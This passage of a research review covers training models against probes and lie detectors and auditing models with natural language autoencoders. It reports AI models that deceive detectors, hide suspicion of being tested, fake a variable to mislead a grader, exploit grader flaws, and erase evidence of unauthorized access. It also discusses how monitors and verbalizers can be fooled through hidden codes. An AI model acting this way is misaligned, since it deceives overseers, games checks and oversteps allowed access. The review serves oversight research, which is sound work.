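Models also stayed more honest when they learned from stored pairs of answers than when they wrote their own answers and received a score for each. Models trained on stored pairs lied less than 25% of the time with any realistically accurate detector. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model learning from stored pairs gets less feedback on what the detector misses.

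A strong KL penalty also helped if the reference model was honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty reduced lying towards zero. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that combining a strong KL penalty with a strong probe penalty could keep models honest in a more realistic coding task. But Brown and colleagues noted that the KL penalty can also preserve concealment.

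Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of the relevant lies. They also recommend limiting exploration, keeping a strong KL penalty, and keeping another monitor out of training to check the result. Their experiments used one dataset, simulated human labellers, and models that developers had already trained to be honest. They doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical for the most advanced models, whose developers have been using weaker and weaker penalties. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn where a detector fails. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion weights, size made no clear difference.

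The first recommendation would be the hardest to follow for self-reports. To find out whether a detector catches 90% of false answers to "Do you believe you are being tested?", developers would need answers they already knew to be false.

### Refitting the probes during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests a case closer to a rewarded self-report, because its probes read the model being trained. The experimenters trained Qwen3-14B to produce activations that a set of probes classified as honest, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. After each training step, they adjusted the probes to fit the new activations. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe design. The model kept its general abilities.

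The experimenters then fitted new probes to the trained model. These probes ranked a dishonest example above an honest one with probability 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. This is the most direct evidence so far that training can act on an internal state and leave it readable.

However, the main test used held-out examples of the same kind as the examples that supplied the training signal. It shows that the model still represents the difference between honest and dishonest text of that kind, but is weaker evidence that a new probe would catch the lies the model still tells under pressure. Refitting the probe also requires labelled examples, which aren't available for self-reports that can't be checked.

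The experimenters also used the same method to try to make models that didn't refuse dangerous requests less harmful, with odd results. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were garbled. Training against a probe can penalise an unwanted state, but it doesn't specify what should replace it. Penalising certain self-reports would have the same weakness.

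When a probe does fail after training, it may have been measuring something else all along. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes fitted only on tasks where the model was supposed to tell the truth. In those tasks, the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so the data can't show which of the two the probe detects. In a task that calls for a lie, the two answers differ, and a probe that detects the prescribed answer will be wrong about the truth. A researcher might conclude that training had destroyed the model's representation of truth when the probe had never tracked it.

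### Whether to keep readings of internals out of training

Many safety researchers think developers should never reward a model on the basis of its internals. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, more mildly recommends that developers prefer not to train a model's written reasoning to look nice, all else equal.

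The case for this position is that developers need an independent check. If they train a model only on its behaviour, they can look at its internals to see whether good behaviour reflects a real improvement. If they have also trained on the internals, a good reading could mean either that the internal state improved or that the reading stopped being accurate. As one commenter on Neel Nanda's defence of this research pointed out, there may then be nothing further upstream to examine.

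Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Internals might reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model did the right thing only because it thought someone was watching. Nanda also argues that interpretability includes many tools, so if training spoils one kind of probe, another kind may still work, and so may a model trained to describe activations.

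In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, proposes that developers could use some tools for reading a model's internals during training and reserve others for testing. The training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, while a final audit can use slower tools that need more compute.

Whether it is better to use a probe in training depends on how well a second tool, kept out of training, detects the remaining dishonest models. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary training makes 80 of 100 models honest, and a probe kept out of training detects 18 of the 20 dishonest ones. Of the 82 models that pass, 2 are dishonest. Now suppose using the probe in training makes 90 models honest, but the remaining 10 all pass the probe. There are fewer dishonest models, but developers can no longer find them unless they held back a second tool.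 If that tool detects 9 of the 10, only 1 of the 91 models that pass is dishonest, and McGrath's approach is better. If the tool has many of the same weaknesses as the first probe and detects only 2, then 8 of the 98 models that pass are dishonest, and developers would have done better to keep the first probe out of training.

There is a little evidence on whether probes held out of training still work afterward. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small Gemma model to prefer responses that a probe scored as less toxic. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, and two held-out probes still scored a toxic response as more toxic than a harmless one 94% of the time. When a text-only classifier chose the preferred responses instead, toxic responses fell further, to 11%, but the held-out probes did worse, at 87%. These results come from one noisy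 run, and the held-out probes were the same kind as the one used in training, only fitted to different examples.

McGrath concedes that interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how independent they can be, and that all the proposed solutions are still hypothetical. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, McGrath says that Goodfire's techniques should stay out of risky frontier training until someone finds a strong solution to this problem. Critics in the thread are wary of the company's incentives. Goodfire had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and it is equipping Silico, its platform for designing models, with techniques for reshaping training data, according to Goodfire's *predictive data debugging*. McGrath replies that frontier developers would make terrible customers and that training on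 internals isn't crucial to the company's profits.

Either policy requires developers to keep some signal out of training, which is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes how a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The error had also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it. Training may distort a signal even when developers keep it out. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewarding a model only for its final answers can still make its reasoning look safer than it is, because a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write its reasoning the same way.

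Nanda is most worried about methods that keep refitting a probe, since these might eventually leave a model that no probe can read. The later experiments on Qwen kept refitting a probe without this happening, which counts against the worry at that scale. Byrnes agrees that the simple version of the technique is a bad idea for language models, but thinks it could work if the reward can't directly change the part of the system being read. RLFR's frozen copy meets that condition. Byrnes adds that even then, a model that happens to deceive without being detected would be rewarded for it.

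For self-reports, a compromise would be to reward answers to checkable questions, such as which expert the router picked, and never answers about goals or suspicions of being tested. Perez and Long similarly advise discarding training examples about moral status. But the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training on one kind may still change the other, as Geiping's results suggest.

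## Audits of released models with separate verbalizers

A separate verbalizer can describe a model's activations without changing that model. But the verbalizer is also a trained model, and its reward usually depends on something other than whether its descriptions are true.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains a verbalizer without labels for what activations mean. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the audited model and turns an activation into text. Another copy, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the text alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must contain a lot of information about the activation.

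The experimenters take an activation *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the audited model, and scale it to a length of 1. They put it into the verbalizer's prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets, *z*. The reconstructor reads *z* and outputs its own version of the activation, *ĥ*(*z*). Training lowers the average squared error:

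$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

The verbalizer gets more reward for its text when the error is smaller. The reconstructor learns to predict *h* from the same texts. A KL penalty helps keep the text readable.

Before this training, both copies learned from guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read passages of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, without seeing any activations. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses.

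Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation *h̄*, and 1 is perfect. Imitation usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from guessing the average.

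### Suspicion that the model did not voice

Anthropic used autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is going to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could use the affair to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

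To count such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random positions in the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader look for signs of suspicion in the explanations. They flagged a transcript if the grader found even one sign. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of its coding assistant, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

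The 5% threshold isn't very reliable. A grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts, because each transcript has 50 explanations that could be flagged. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, a sample of 50 transcripts would still contain two or fewer false alarms about one time in nine. A rate just above 5% in an evaluation is therefore weak evidence of suspicion.

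Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three indirect checks. They compared evaluations with ordinary use, where suspicion should be rarer. They also added a pattern to the activations that should make the model more or less suspicious. They computed this pattern by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that didn't. Finally, they had Claude rewrite test questions to look like ordinary requests. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab.

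The method flagged ordinary use less often than it flagged most evaluations. Adding the pattern moved the flagged share in the expected direction on all six evaluations where it was tried. Rewriting the questions lowered the share or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise.

This is good evidence that the measure tracks something related to testing, but that may not be a belief. A realistic rewrite removes the features that make a question look like an exam, so the activations would change even if the model had no view about its own situation. A verbalizer that knows what benchmarks look like could then add the suspicion itself. Some explanations named the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure rises and falls with suspicion, not that a score of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

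The blackmail test was the only one where the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and there the autoencoder found less suspicion than the model voiced. One reason is that the 50 sampled positions are a small part of a response thousands of words long. But even explanations of activations right next to the voiced suspicion did not mention it.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing ground truth in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed that someone was evaluating it, and to leave that belief out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained on questions with known answers to answer questions about activations. None of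 these tools predicted the symbol reliably.

Donnelly and colleagues didn't test autoencoders. The symbol is also an imperfect label. The model added it to 99.7% of its answers on one multiple-choice test but only 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests, so it may partly be a reaction to exam-like questions. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate on the harmful requests to 94.3%, which suggests that the symbol is indeed linked to the idea of being evaluated.

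### Unvoiced reasoning about a grader

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task that told the model not to use macros. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". It never mentioned a grader in its writing, but the verbalizer's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts another case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview gained access it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. According to the newsletter post *41 days*, Anthropic reported that the later Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about graders without saying so in about 5% of training episodes.

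A small experiment on Opus 4.6 gives causal evidence that such explanations can describe something the model uses. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one activation, ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random pattern. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

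The most convincing audit result is one the investigators could check without the autoencoder. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned the other language long before the model used it, which led the investigators to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

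### Better reconstruction, worse reporting

Reconstruction error can be low even when the text is false or unreadable. In early runs without the imitation stage, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved, because the reconstructor had learned to decode text that people couldn't read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their finished autoencoders used hidden codes. They shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor, which should have broken any code that depended on exact wording or order. The share of variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising the text or removing its contradictions caused a larger drop, but those changes also remove information. They still think hidden codes would probably develop under strong enough optimisation.

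These tests can miss a code made of false statements, because a good paraphrase or translation keeps a false statement false. Suppose that a verbalizer wrote "conversation" whenever it meant "test" and vice versa, and that the reconstructor swapped the words back before reading. Write *V* for the verbalizer, *R* for the reconstructor and σ for the swap. Then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

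The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but an auditor would read the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï (2026) uses this argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* to prove that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the text will inform a reader correctly.

Codes of this kind appear in small experiments. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained toy autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. When Dingeto replaced it with a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of these false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Denamganaï made a similar swap on two released autoencoders and found signs of a private convention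 in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) shows that the score depends little on whether the explanations are true. Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another on imitation data in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. A separate judge then rated the claims in the explanations against the text.

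| Imitation data | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | True claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

Both autoencoders usually identified the last word of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner suggest that a few correct details like this may be enough for a good reconstruction. False statements may also differ from text to text in ways that the reconstructor can learn.

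Larger models do better. According to Zhang and Turner, the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Anthropic found that the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, more than 75% of claims had no support in the text. Some of these claims may still be correct, since the model might have been thinking about something that wasn't in the text.

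The same explanations were still informative enough that a judge given only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards an explanation for singling out an activation, even if it describes that activation wrongly.

Denamganaï's experiments support this distinction. A language model read the explanations and had to choose between a true account of a conversation and versions with one or two claims altered. Denamganaï scaled the scores so that 0% was the model's performance when given another conversation's explanation and 100% was a perfect score. With the correct explanations, the model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with at least 92% when it read the conversation itself. An auditor needs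 this precision to tell whether a model suspected a test or merely discussed one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to look for themes rather than details, and to trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby positions. They found that recurring claims about the text were more often true. Nobody knows whether this also holds for claims about what a model believes, where auditors would most like to use the rule.

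### Reading the model or reading its input

Even a true explanation may describe only the text the model was reading. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier kinds of verbalizer on questions such as which currency a country uses. They also asked the same language model the questions, giving it only the original text instead of activations. For Llama 3.1, the better verbalizer and the text-only model both averaged 64%. For Ministral, the verbalizer averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. Good performance on such questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer reveals anything about the model's internals.

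They then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as the better verbalizer on most questions, so a verbalizer could succeed by reconstructing the text and answering from its own knowledge. In another experiment, the verbalizer had knowledge that the audited model lacked, and it often presented that knowledge as if it had come from the activations. An auditor might conclude that a model had dangerous knowledge when only the verbalizer had it.

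Bazzani and Mossing found a more encouraging result with autoencoders. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text. The explanations evidently contained information that the model had registered but didn't report when asked. But Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a capable enough model could find the information there.

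Explanations have been less useful for predicting what a model would do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked AI investigators to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Autoencoders and two other activation-based tools did not improve predictions compared with reading the transcript. The autoencoder's output explicitly identified a cause for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour.

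*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai, 2026) compares self-reports, activation oracles and autoencoders. On three sets of test questions, Qwen2.5-7B's self-reports indicated that it was probably being evaluated more often than the other two methods did, both of which indicated this less than 5% of the time. The comparison included no ordinary conversations, so a model that always reported being tested would have scored best, and the higher rate doesn't show that the self-reports were more accurate. With other models, the oracle sometimes indicated more awareness than the self-reports and sometimes less.

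When one of Bai's oracles gave a reason for suspecting a test, it also mentioned the "structured format" and "specific layer", which were features of its own prompt and not of the conversation it was supposed to describe. This fault didn't appear in released oracles with broader training, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still lists invented content and vagueness among the main problems with current oracles. The question put to an oracle can make invention easier by suggesting an answer, which can't happen with an autoencoder because it isn't given a question.

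Bai also extracted predictions from an autoencoder's explanations of prompts that asked for a story. The stories contradicted 39.2% of these predictions. The explanations addressed fewer than 5% of the questions that Bai had put to the other methods, so it was hard to test whether the methods agreed.

### Whether a copy would be an honest reader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer might report honestly when the audited model would not, because its reward encourages it to convey everything in the activation. This is an advantage over asking the model, since a verbalizer gets no reward for reassuring anyone and scores lower if it leaves out something the reconstructor needs.

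However, the reward doesn't encourage explanations to include everything an auditor needs. If a model has a lasting goal that adds the same pattern *g* to every activation, then *h* = *g* + *v*, where *v* varies with the text. The reconstructor can learn to add *g* to every reconstruction, whatever the explanation contains. The error then depends only on how well the explanation conveys *v*, so mentioning the goal doesn't increase the reward. Zhang and Turner saw something similar when they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every example in the imitation data. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, since it took up space and didn't help distinguish activations, just as a true sentence that applied to all of them wouldn't have.

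Activation oracles can develop a similar blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to keep a secret word and then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, and oracles trained on models with other secrets named it 71% of the time. Oracles trained on models with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word inside these oracles, so the oracles had the information but did not report it. A likely reason is that the word was always present during their training, so it never helped them choose between answers.

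A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the audited model raises a further problem because it inherits the model's knowledge and habits. In one of Anthropic's tests, investigators examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in automated graders and to hide this. Investigators with an autoencoder could identify the cause of the behavior without seeing the training data. But both halves of the autoencoder had started as copies of that model, so they had already learned about the flaws. The explanations may have combined information from the activation with the verbalizer's own knowledge. That helped in this test, but a verbalizer could also use such knowledge to explain an activation unrelated to graders.

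If the audited model strategically conceals a goal, the verbalizer, which is a copy of it, might conceal the goal too. The verbalizer's prompt describes the task as an important investigation of a language model's activations, which could be enough for it to recognise an audit. Reconstruction training would penalise omissions that raised the reconstruction error, but the verbalizer could avoid the penalty by sharing a private code with the reconstructor, or by omitting something that barely affects the error. No experiment has shown a verbalizer doing this, and a verbalizer with the same goal as the audited model may not be able to coordinate with the reconstructor through training.

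Anthropic usually starts its autoencoders from early versions of the Claude models, which reduces this risk if concealment develops later in training. An unrelated model would be safer still, but may not be able to read the activations. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it correctly answered at most 20% of the questions in any category, while a copy of Llama answered 41% to 84%.

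### If training used the explanations

Developers might train the verbalizer to make fewer false claims, as Bazzani and Mossing did by having a judge reward claims that the text supported and penalise those it contradicted. A short period of this training made the explanations more accurate, but a longer one made them vague and full of hedges. A model might learn to answer the same way if raters punished every mistake. The judge also could not check claims about the model's internal states, such as "the model suspects a test", so the training could make the verbalizer more reliable about the text without improving its claims about the model.

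Rewarding the audited model for harmless-looking explanations would be riskier, because its weights would no longer be fixed. A frozen copy of the model could miss a suspicion that the trained model doesn't voice, so the verbalizer would have to read the model being trained. Training could then increase the reward by moving the suspicion instead of removing it. A small move might be enough. In the Haiku test, explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the flaws in graders, but those from autoencoders trained at two-thirds of the model's depth didn't.

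The computation that autoencoders require currently limits this kind of training. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to read every position in a large training run. Developers could read a small sample instead, but they would then be less likely to notice if the explanations stopped working.

Dingeto proposes training the audited model to keep chosen information readable, instead of penalising it for what a verbalizer finds. In toy models trained this way, newly trained verbalizers gave almost perfect descriptions of that information, and no codes developed. In a small pretrained language model, a new probe could read the information reliably, but a new verbalizer's descriptions of it were correct less than half the time. The method also requires correct labels, which developers don't have for a suspicion the model hasn't voiced.
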